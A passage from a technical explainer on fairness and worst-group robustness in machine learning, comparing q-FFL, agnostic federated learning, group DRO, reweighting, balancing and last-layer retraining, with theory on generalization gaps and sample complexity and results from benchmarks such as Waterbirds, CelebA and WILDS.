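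How much the method helps depends a lot on how different the clients are. *Federated Fairness Analytics* (2024) also used CIFAR-10. Switching from FedAvg to q-FedAvg improved fairness significantly when clients had different mixes of pictures, but made no difference to several measures of fairness when the mixes were similar. This is expected because clients with similar data have similar losses and therefore similar weights.

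But q-FFL doesn't help every client whose data differ from the others'. *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?* (2023) tested it on a language task with Reddit users as clients, comparing the shared model with the model each user could have trained alone. q-FFL neither reduced the number of users for whom the shared model was worse nor made accuracy more even. Extra weight helps a client when a different shared model would serve it better but the other clients have had more influence on training. If a user's loss is high because their writing is hard to predict, there may be no better shared model for them.

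### Aiming at the average of powers, hitting the maximum

AFL ought to do better for the worst-served client, since that is the client it is designed to help. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on datasets from the AFL paper. Adult consists of US census records, and the model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One client has the people with doctorates and the other has everyone else. Fashion MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes, and three clients have one type each (shirts, pullovers and T-shirts). *A Fair Federated Learning Framework With Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same setup and describes it as a very extreme case. The worst-served client is the one with the doctorate holders in Adult and the one with the shirts in Fashion MNIST.

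| | Adult, doctorate holders | Fashion MNIST, shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training ($q = 0$) | 69.9% ± 0.4 | 66.0% ± 0.7 |
| AFL | 73.0% ± 2.2 | 71.4% ± 4.2 |
| q-FFL, $q > 0$ | 74.1% ± 0.6 | 74.2% ± 0.3 |

Both methods helped the worst-served client, and q-FFL with a finite $q$ did better than AFL on AFL's target. This doesn't establish that q-FFL protects the worst-off better, because both of its leads are smaller than AFL's error bars. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, AFL reached about 74.5% on shirts, slightly more than q-FFL's figure. The lead on Adult is also less meaningful because about three quarters of the doctorate holders in the data earned more than $50,000, so a model that answered yes for all of them would score about 74%.

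The more telling difference is that AFL's results varied several times as much between runs as q-FFL's. When each client has only one type of clothing, moving weight to the shirts teaches the model to answer "shirt" more often, which hurts the pullovers and T-shirts. One of those may then become the worst-served client, and the weight shifts again. q-FFL's weights change smoothly with the losses and reach zero only for a client whose loss is zero, so training is probably steadier. Li and colleagues also stress that a developer can tune $q$, which allows several attempts with q-FFL but only one with AFL.

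Another possible reason is that both objectives are applied to the training examples, and the model with the lowest worst-client loss on those is not necessarily the best one for the same client's future cases. This risk is greatest when the worst-served client has few examples, as the doctorate holders do. The weight that q-FFL leaves on the other clients may then limit overfitting to those few examples. Mohri and colleagues prove a bound on the loss on new data, but it becomes loose when a client that could dominate the mixture has little data.

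In later experiments, q-FFL also improved accuracy on shirts, but the results don't settle whether AFL or q-FFL is better. *AdaFed* (2024) used a small neural network on the same three types of clothing and averaged the results over five runs. Compared with FedAvg, q-FFL raised accuracy on shirts from 64.3% to 71.3% but lowered average accuracy from 80.4% to 78.5%. In *FAIRVAR* (2025), accuracy varied more across clients under AFL than under FedAvg, and about as much under q-FFL as under FedAvg. But FedAvg already averaged 94% in the setting where the clients differed most, so there was little for either method to improve.

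### From three clients to a phone network

Mohri and colleagues tested AFL with only two or three clients, which they call domains. The original algorithm would be hard to apply to a phone keyboard with millions of users. The server would need a weight for every phone and an up-to-date loss to adjust it, but most phones are out of reach in any given round. One person's recent typing is also too small a sample to measure reliably how well the model serves them.

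*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* avoids this problem by sorting the clients' data into a few large domains. The server keeps one weight per domain, and the phones do several steps of training between messages, as in FedAvg. The harder domain improved in a test on Stack Overflow posts and in a live test on a Spanish phone keyboard. This makes AFL usable on a real network, but it now protects domains rather than individual clients, and a domain's average can hide people the model serves badly. The developer also has to decide what the domains are.

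Other work has reduced the communication itself. Distributionally robust federated averaging (2020) also optimizes for the worst mixture of clients, and it lets clients train for several steps between updates of the weights. *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (2022) treats AFL as one of a broader class of problems in which one side minimizes and the other maximizes. Under suitable assumptions, its algorithm cuts the remaining error by a constant factor in every round, so each further digit of precision takes the same number of rounds.

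*FedeRage* (2026) returns to the problem of phones that are available at different times. It takes the mixture of data that this uneven availability produces and trains for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of it. At a distance of zero this is ordinary federated training, and at the largest distance it is fully worst-case training. The developer chooses the distance, as with $q$, but it represents how wrong the observed mixture might be rather than how much priority the worst-off should have.

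All the methods that protect only against bad mixtures have the same weakness as group DRO. They assume that each client's data represents that client accurately, even if the client is a clinic with 40 patients on file. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) points this out about AFL and the 2020 method.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data*, allow for error in each client's data by considering a set of distributions close to what the client has observed. The set can be larger for a client whose data are less reliable. The model then has to do well on the worst mixture of the worst distributions in these sets. If the sets are large enough, this worst-case loss is, with high probability, an upper limit on the loss on new data. So far the empirical evidence for the algorithm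 comes from simulations.

Preparing for the worst data within a client again risks training on errors, such as readings from a broken sensor. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) addresses this by measuring the distance between distributions differently, so that the method can discount a few extreme points while still preparing for real shifts. However, data from a person with unusual needs can also look like extreme points.

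## Why can a group be well served in training and badly served afterwards?

Group DRO, AFL and q-FFL all measure losses on training examples, but people depend on how the model does on new cases. A group's generalization gap is its loss on new data minus its loss on the training data. Write $\hat L_g$ for group $g$'s training loss and $\delta_g$ for its gap. The worst-group loss in use is then

$$\max_g \left(\hat L_g + \delta_g\right),$$

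and worst-group training aims only at the first term. The gap tends to be larger for small groups, because a few dozen examples are a poor sample of everyone in the group. If a model can bring the training loss to zero for every group, the gaps alone decide which group is worst off.

### Perfect scores for everyone

A model is overparameterized if it has enough capacity to fit every training example, as most modern neural networks do. If such a model has zero loss on every example, its average loss and its loss on every group are also zero. Since a loss cannot be negative, the model is optimal for average-loss training, group DRO, AFL and q-FFL. Another model that also has zero loss on every example is equally optimal, even if it does far worse on new cases from a small group.

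The group weights lose their effect for the same reason. They multiply each example's gradient, which is almost zero once the model fits that example.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem in their 2019 paper on group DRO. They took pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for the two image datasets and the language model BERT for MultiNLI, and trained them further with the usual light regularization until the loss was nearly zero. On CelebA, both average-loss training and group DRO reached about 100% accuracy on the worst group's training photographs. On new photographs, both classified only 41.1% of the worst group correctly. Average accuracy on new photographs was about 95% for both, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the problem.

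On MultiNLI, the two methods gave nearly the same result, with 65.7% for average-loss training and 66.4% for group DRO. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO reached 76.9% on the worst group and average-loss training only 60.0%, although both models classified every training picture correctly. The zero-loss argument is consistent with this difference, because the objectives rank all models that fit the training data perfectly as equal, but training can still arrive at different ones. The group weights still affect the early steps of training, and on Waterbirds they may have led the network to rely more on the bird and less on the background.

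### Making errors unavoidable

The choice between models A and B in the example of the ninety people and the ten exists only because neither model is right about everyone. Regularization brings such choices back by preventing a perfect fit. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. A weight penalty adds the sum of the squared parameters, times a constant, to the loss. The usual constant for ResNet-50 is 0.0001, and they raised it to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. Early stopping ends the training after a small number of passes through the data. These are the accuracies on the worst group in new data:

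| | Light regularization | Strong weight penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average-loss training | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, average-loss training | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, average-loss training | 65.7% | – | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

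(The dashes are there because a stronger penalty made BERT no better or even worse.)

On the image datasets, regularization made average-loss training worse for the worst group. When a model can't fit every example, minimizing the average loss pushes its mistakes into the smallest groups, where they raise the average least. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, average-loss training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training pictures right, while group DRO got 97.5%. Their average accuracy on new pictures was similar, at 95.7% and 96.6%. A developer who adds regularization to help the worst group but keeps the average loss may therefore harm that group.

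Early stopping is already common for language models, because average accuracy levels off quickly and developers usually fine-tune for only a few passes. Sagawa and colleagues confirmed that training to convergence gave an equally high average, but the length of training changed group DRO's accuracy on its worst MultiNLI group by 11 points.

### An allowance for small groups

Even with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Two groups with equal training losses would therefore fare very differently in use. Sagawa and colleagues added an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

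$$\min_f \max_g \left(\hat L_g(f) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The formula uses a square root because the error of an average over $n$ examples typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $C = 2$, the 56 waterbirds on land get an allowance of 0.27, while a group of 3,500 pictures, about the size of the largest, gets 0.03. Group DRO now treats the small group as worst off until its training loss is about 0.23 below the large group's.

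The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, removing more than a third of worst-group errors. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose only 1.1 points because the gaps there differed less. $C = 2$ worked best on Waterbirds. At $C = 4$, the allowance was too large for the actual gap, so the small groups did better but large ones, such as landbirds on land, did worse.

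The adjustment can't replace regularization. All models that fit the training data perfectly have the same adjusted objective, $C/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group, so the adjustment can't distinguish between them. It also wouldn't change average-loss training, where it only adds a constant.

Choosing $C$ and the penalty takes held-out examples from each group and many training runs. Jo and colleagues (2026) use the same square root in a method that also guards against changes within groups, where each group's allowance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) drop the formula and adjust each group's allowance during training to reduce the loss on held-out data. This avoids trying every combination of allowances, which would take 10,000 training runs for four groups with ten values each. They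 report large gains for the worst group when both the mix of groups and the data within groups change. But their procedure also adjusts most of the network to the held-out data, so those examples are no longer an independent check, and a model can overfit a small group's held-out examples too.

### Why extra weight wears off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting influences a model early in training and then less and less, so it often has little effect on which perfect model training ends up with. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. At first the heavily weighted class dominated the predictions. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect was gone for most of the weightings. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted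 models agreed on the label of a new picture, compared with 78% of models that had the same weighting but different random starting points. A language model trained to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning showed the same pattern.

The reason is in the shape of the usual loss. If the model gets an example right by a margin of $s$, meaning that the score for the right answer is $s$ higher than for the wrong one, the loss is about $e^{-s}$. Multiplying it by 256 gives

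$$256\,e^{-s} = e^{-(s - 5.5)},$$

so the extra weight has the same effect as a margin that is 5.5 smaller. That matters when margins are around 5. But a model that already gets every example right can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores, so the margins keep growing, and once they are in the hundreds a difference of 5.5 is negligible. For linear models, theory shows that training approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on how much they weigh. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account for deep networks, including cases where the weights themselves change during training.

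In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a weight penalty restored some of the effect of the group weights, since it keeps the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton find the penalty unsatisfying because the influence of the group weights then depends on the penalty's setting, which has no obvious connection to those weights.

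Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to methods whose weights change as training goes on, group DRO among them. The idea is easiest to see in linear regression with more parameters than examples. Take three parameters, starting at zero, and two examples:

- inputs $(1, 0, 1)$, with the correct output 3;
- inputs $(0, 1, 1)$, with the correct output 0.

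Every gradient step adds some multiple of the first example's inputs and some multiple of the second's, so the parameters always have the form $(a, b, a+b)$. The only parameters of that form that fit both examples are $(2, -1, 1)$. The parameters $(3, 0, 0)$ also fit both, but they don't have this form, so no weighting can reach them. As long as both examples keep some weight and the loss goes to zero, changing the weights affects the path and speed of training but not the final parameters.

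Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a model with 784 parameters. Average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved a version of this result for very wide neural networks with a squared loss, and showed that a small weight penalty does not help. If the penalized model's training loss is below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary average-loss training by at most about a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The penalty has to be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, which agrees with the very large penalties Sagawa and colleagues needed.

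This result applies to extremely wide networks trained for an extremely long time, and real networks may behave differently. Even within the theory, a network with better general training beforehand can reach a better end point, because the end point depends on the starting point. Changing the loss can also help. If the loss falls with the margin $s$ as $1/s$ instead of $e^{-s}$, four times the weight gives $4/s = 1/(s/4)$, which has the same effect as dividing the margin by four. That ratio stays the same however large the margins become, so the weights keep their influence.

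### Memorizing the exceptions

If the weights don't decide which perfectly fitting model training reaches, something else must explain why that model so often fails small groups. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the model while giving every group equal total weight. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in new data. Wider networks had a lower average error, but once they fit all the training data, their worst-group error rose above 60%. Similarly, on Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

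A large model can reach a perfect training score in two ways. It can follow the spurious clue, such as the background, and memorize the examples for which the clue is wrong. Or it can learn the real features, such as the shape of the bird, and memorize the examples that are too unclear to classify that way. Training tends towards solutions with small parameters, and every memorized example makes the parameters larger, so training tends towards whichever solution requires memorizing fewer examples.

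In one of their simulations, the clue was wrong for 300 of 3,000 training examples. The real features were noisy enough that a model using them alone would misclassify about 16% of all examples, or roughly 480. Following the clue therefore left fewer examples to memorize, and the large models did follow it. They scored perfectly on the 300 exceptions in training but badly on new cases of the same kind, because memorizing an example doesn't help with the next one. If the groups are equally large, the clue is wrong for 1,500 examples, so relying on the real features leaves fewer to memorize. When Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues balanced the groups, large models did better for the worst group than small ones did.

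They also proved a version of this for a simplified linear model. With enough extra capacity, the model's worst-group error is at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing, whereas without that capacity the error can stay below a quarter. The theorem applies only when the clue is right for at least 99.95% of the training data, but the simulations and the photographs show the effect at more ordinary proportions.

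This also explains why removing examples from the large groups can work better than adding weight to the small ones. Only removing examples changes how many the model has to memorize. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut CelebA down until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the photographs. A large network trained on those misclassified 15.1% of the worst group, an error rate about ten percentage points lower than that of the best reweighted model trained on the full dataset.

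### What newer work has changed

The basic finding has held up. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on the cat and dog pictures, again found that the weights affected predictions early in training and then lost their effect. Newer work is more precise about when weights help.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could separate the two common digits by step 40, the common from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare ones from each other only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time the network takes to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how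 strongly the distinction shows up in the labels. Ten times as many examples make it show up about $\sqrt{10}$ times more strongly, so the network learns the common digits roughly three times sooner. Suitable weights bring the learning times close together, but training ends at the same point with or without them. Besides preventing a perfect fit, early stopping therefore ends training while the weights still make a difference.

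Another approach trains the whole network on average loss and then retrains only its last layer on held-out examples. The last layer has far fewer parameters, so it often can't fit every example, and weighting has some effect again. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) is about how to choose the loss weights for this step. A 2023 study found that retraining the last layer helps the worst group even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. But *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found an improvement over average-loss training only when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data. If so, the benefit comes from the balance and not from the retraining, and someone still has to find enough examples of the small group.

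Group DRO can still help in a large network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports fairly consistent gains on most datasets from applying it to models that already relied on a spurious clue. On one artificial dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost zero to about 50%, but lowered accuracy on the majority groups.

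Large pretrained models are the main open case. According to Zhai and colleagues' theory, a better starting point should help, and a short fine-tuning run amounts to early stopping. But a larger model can memorize a small group's examples more easily. The last-layer experiments of 2025 used ResNet-50 and a small version of BERT, which are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so they can't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

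### A guarantee worth fifty examples

Regularization can shrink a gap, but it can't supply information about people who are missing from the data. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri and colleagues worked out how much a developer can conclude from the data of unequally large clients. Let $m_k$ be the number of examples from client $k$ and $m$ the total. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the following holds for every model $h$ and every mixture $\lambda$ in the allowed set $\Lambda$:

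$$L_\lambda(h) \le \hat L_\lambda(h) + 2R(\lambda) + M\eta + M\sqrt{\frac{s(\lambda)}{2m}\log\frac{N_\eta}{\delta}}.$$

The left side is the loss on new data from the mixture, and $\hat L_\lambda(h)$ is the loss on the training data with the same mixture weights. $R(\lambda)$ measures how well the available models could fit pure noise. $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $N_\eta$ is the number of mixtures it takes to approximate all those in $\Lambda$ to within $\eta$. The skewness $s(\lambda)$ measures how far the mixture is from the proportions in the training data:

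$$s(\lambda) = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{m_k/m} = m\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{m_k}.$$

If the future mixture matches the data, so that $\lambda_k = m_k/m$, the skewness is 1 and the bound is the standard one for $m$ examples. A developer who wants to protect every client has to allow all mixtures. The sum of squares is then largest when all the weight is on one client, where it equals $m/m_k$, and the worst case is the client with the fewest examples:

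$$\max_\lambda s(\lambda) = \frac{m}{\min_k m_k}.$$

(The paper omits the factor $m$ from this maximum, but its definition gives the value above.) The total $m$ cancels in the bound, since $s/(2m)$ becomes $1/(2\min_k m_k)$. With 10,000 examples in total and 50 from the smallest client, the skewness is 200, and the last term is as large as it would be for a dataset of 50 examples. At 95% confidence for a single mixture, and for a loss between 0 and 1, that term is 0.17, compared with 0.01 for 10,000 examples from the right mixture. The bound on $R(\lambda)$ grows with the skewness in the same way.

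The other clients' data may help the smallest client, because a model can learn things from the large clients that are also true of the small one. The bound is a limit on what the developer can be sure of in advance, not a prediction.

For a mixture made up of client $k$ alone, the last term is a constant divided by $\sqrt{m_k}$, the same form as the allowance in group DRO. Mohri and colleagues use it in the opposite way. Their training objective penalizes the opponent for choosing a skewed mixture, which makes the guarantee more reliable but weaker. This penalty shifts weight away from small clients, whereas the group DRO allowance shifts weight towards them.

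A smaller set of mixtures has a similar effect. Suppose two clients have 9,950 and 50 examples, and the developer is sure that the small one will never make up more than a tenth of the use. The skewness is then at most 2.8, and the guarantee is about as good as with 3,500 examples. But the guarantee now covers only the average loss over such a mixture, where the small client's loss has a weight of at most a tenth.

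Pooling phones into large domains, as in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, gives a bound that depends on the smallest domain instead of the phone with the fewest examples. That bound applies to each phone only if the phone's data is a mixture of the domains' data, so it doesn't cover someone whose writing is unlike the writing in any domain.

### Asking the right group for more data

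The AFL bound takes the data as given. When a developer can collect more, it matters a great deal which groups the new examples come from. Researchers call this problem multi-distribution learning, and the goal is to use as few examples as possible to find a model whose worst-group loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any available model achieves.

Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao introduced a version of the problem in 2017, in which some available model is right about every case in every group. In the simplest form of their method, different groups may end up with different models:

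1. Draw examples from all the groups together and train a model whose average error over the groups is at most $\varepsilon/2$.
2. Test it on a few new examples from each group. At most half of the groups can have an error above $\varepsilon$, or the average would be too high.
3. Set aside the groups that the model serves well, and repeat with the rest.

Each round at least halves the number of remaining groups, so a hundred groups take about seven rounds. With $k$ groups, the total number of samples needed grows as $(d + k)/\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of cases that the available models can label in every possible way. According to *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025), methods that fix the sample sizes in advance need on the order of $dk/\varepsilon$ samples. Adding a group therefore requires fewer extra samples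 when the developer can use earlier results to decide whom to sample next.

The more realistic case is that no model is perfect. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) showed for a finite set $H$ of models that the extra cost of many groups is again only additive. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) compares the two approaches. Drawing equally many examples from each group takes a total of at least about

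$$\frac{k\log|H|}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{against} \qquad \frac{\log|H| + k\log(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

with adaptive sampling, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Take a hundred groups, $\log|H| = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Ignoring constant factors, the first formula gives 10 million examples and the second about 176,000. Roughly speaking, 100,000 of those go into learning the model that all the groups share, and the other 76,000 into keeping track of which groups it serves badly, or 760 for each group.

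For infinite sets of models, later papers, including *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023), reached the corresponding rate of $(d + k)/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the known lower limit up to small factors. The 2023 paper concludes that learning for many groups is essentially no harder than learning for one, if difficulty is measured only by the number of examples.

When no model is perfect, the known methods that reach this rate need a number of sampling rounds that grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, rather than about seven. That may be a problem if each round is a survey, though not if it is a database query. For an overparameterized network, $d$ is larger than the number of training examples, so the formula gives no guarantee. The theory also assumes an unlimited supply of new examples from every group, as the convergence proof for group DRO does. A company whose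 reward model shows the same gap for one group of users can pay more of them to compare outputs, but a clinic that has treated 50 patients with a rare disease can't send 760 records, however well the server chooses whom to ask.

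## Does worst-group training beat simpler methods?

Group DRO is more complicated than two alternatives. A developer who knows the groups can make them equally large and minimize the average loss, or train on the average loss and then correct the last part of the model. Several teams have compared these methods since 2020, and the best choice depends mostly on why the model serves the worst-off group badly.

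### Balancing

Two common ways to balance groups are resampling and subsampling. Resampling draws examples from every group equally often, so the examples of a small group are repeated many times. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training pictures on Waterbirds.

Idrissi and colleagues' rerun cast doubt on group DRO's lead on Waterbirds but confirmed it on MultiNLI. They also tracked worst-group accuracy during training. It peaked early and then declined with group DRO and with group weights based on size. It was more stable with subsampling, especially on Waterbirds, so stopping at the right moment matters less when a developer subsamples.

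The best-known success of group DRO outside its founding experiments is on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not. It is one of ten datasets in the *WILDS* benchmark (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), and the only one on which group DRO beat average-loss training. Koh and Sagawa had helped introduce group DRO the year before, so they had no reason to make it look bad. The average-loss model correctly classified 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group, where the groups depend on a comment's toxicity and the identities it mentions. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

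However, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, without any information about who the comments mention, gave 69.2%. The gap between that and Group DRO's 70.0% is smaller than the variation between runs. Group DRO used four groups, defined by toxicity and by whether the comment mentions Black people. Balancing those same four groups gave only 66.2%, so the learned weights helped with that grouping, but balancing by toxicity alone did about as well without them.

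### Only the last layer

Most of the layers in an image classifier turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer computes a score as a weighted sum of those features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that a model that relies on the background of a bird picture has often still learned features that describe the bird, and that retraining only the last layer on held-out data can correct the model.

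In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used this method to find out what group DRO improves. They trained models in several ways on six datasets, then replaced each model's last layer with a new one trained on held-out data with equally many examples from every group. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of average-loss training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. After retraining, no method aimed at the worst group led by more than one or two points on any dataset. Group DRO had evidently changed how the model weighted its features much more than it had improved the features themselves.

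Kirichenko had helped to develop last-layer retraining, so this was not an independent test. The method also needs group labels, though only for the held-out data, and it takes much less computation than retraining a whole network. Izmailov and colleagues then trained a newer pretrained network on average loss and retrained its last layer. It reached 97% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 92% in CelebA. Group DRO, using an older network in 2019, had scored about six points lower on Waterbirds and three points lower on CelebA.

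### Places the model has never seen

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image collections, each made up of several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. It hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. It tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

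Average-loss training reached 67.0% on average and group DRO 65.5%. About three quarters of the gap came from one collection, DomainNet, where average-loss training scored 41.2% and group DRO 33.7%. Their averages on the other six collections differed by less than half a point. No method beat average-loss training by a significant margin. Part of the reason was that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave average-loss training a larger network, randomly altered training images and careful tuning. With these changes, it beat the published results of more specialized methods.

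This does not contradict the theory behind group DRO, which covers new mixtures of groups the model has seen, not hidden domains. The other nine datasets of Koh and colleagues also test the model on new domains, such as new hospitals, cameras or years, and group DRO scored lower than average-loss training on all nine.

One of the nine shows that the worst-served group can change over time. The model classifies satellite images into 62 types of building and land use, and is trained on images taken before 2013. On other images from those years, the average-loss model was about 69% accurate in Africa, ten points higher than in Europe or Asia. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy in Africa fell to 32.3%, while accuracy in every other region stayed above 55%.

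Koh and colleagues used years as the groups for group DRO, which reached 30.8% in Africa. Using regions would probably not have helped either, because Africa was among the best-served regions in the older images and group DRO would have given the extra weight to other regions. Replacing half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018 did help, and ordinary average-loss training then reached 48.6% in the worst region.

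### Patients and faces

Often, though, a model will serve only groups that appear in its training data, and it still performs worse for some of them. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, using two large collections of chest X-rays. They grouped patients by race and ethnicity, by sex and by age, and trained models to detect fractures, collapsed lungs and the absence of any finding. For every method, they chose the hyperparameters that gave the best result for the worst-off group.

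No method, including group DRO, did significantly better for the worst-off group than average-loss training with balanced groups, and balancing beat plain average-loss training only in some cases. Methods that push error rates to be equal succeeded at strong settings, but they made the model worse for every group. Zhang and colleagues note that Pfohl and colleagues had already found no significant benefit from group DRO in tabular data.

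This study's labels are a weakness. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and earlier evaluations found the software surprisingly inaccurate on the "no finding" label. If its errors are more common for one group of patients, the group with the worst score may not be the one for which the model actually performs worst.

A newer benchmark found similar results. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned each method separately on seven image datasets and averaged five runs. The table shows percentages for the worst-served group. These are accuracy, except on the two skin datasets, where they are the chance that the model ranks a malignant case above a benign one.

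| Dataset (groups) | Average-loss training | Resampling | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Random augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, wavy hair (gender) | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| UTKFace (race) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| FairFace (gender) | 66.3 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 67.7 |
| Facet (gender) | 64.3 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.9 |
| HAM10000, skin (age) | 84.7 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
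| Fitz17k, skin (skin type) | 88.4 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Waterbirds | 84.2 | 84.9 | 89.1 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

Group DRO beat average-loss training on two of the seven datasets, and by more than a point only on Fitz17k. Random augmentation, which alters the training images at random and ignores the groups, was better on six and tied on the seventh.

The comparison puts group DRO at a slight disadvantage. Among its trained versions, Tan and colleagues preferred those that improved results for both groups, and among these the one with the smallest gap between groups, which may not have the best worst-group score. The Waterbirds scores are also averages over both kinds of bird, so they partly hide results on the rare combinations of bird and background, where group DRO is known for doing well.

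Last-layer retraining raised the score by almost five points on Waterbirds but lowered it on four of the six datasets with groups of people. Tan and colleagues suspect that spurious correlations are easier to fix than differences between social groups, and that tests on Waterbirds therefore make methods look better than they are.

A likely explanation is that the small groups in Waterbirds are the ones where the background and the bird suggest different labels, so giving them extra weight pushes the model to rely on the bird. Dividing patients by age usually doesn't separate a reliable clue from a misleading one. If a model does worse on older patients because their X-rays are harder to read, giving those X-rays more weight adds no information about how to read them. Anything that makes the model better at reading X-rays in general may help older patients more.

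Larger models do not reliably close the gaps either. Tan and colleagues tested general-purpose vision-language models without training them on these tasks. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, average worst-group accuracy was 75.7% with 7 billion parameters, 68.2% with 32 billion, and 76.3% with 72 billion. These models date from 2025 and are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the pattern may have changed.

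### Choosing which model to keep

A developer usually trains dozens of versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. Which held-out data the developer uses can matter more than the training method. On one of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets, which contains images of digits with misleading colors, average-loss training scored 34.2%, 52.0% or 58.5%, depending only on the held-out data used to choose the model. With each choice of held-out data, group DRO scored within three points of average-loss training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing the model.

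For methods aimed at the worst group, the usual rule requires held-out examples with group labels. Liu and colleagues tested what happens without them. Their own method, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, collects the training examples that it gets wrong, and then trains a second model with extra weight on those. They compared it with two others that also do without group labels in training. One minimizes the average loss of the highest-loss examples (CVaR). The other, Learning from Failure, uses a deliberately biased model to find the examples that need more weight. These are the worst-group accuracies on new data when they chose the hyperparameters by average or by worst-group accuracy:

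| | Waterbirds, by average | Waterbirds, by worst group | CelebA, by average | CelebA, by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

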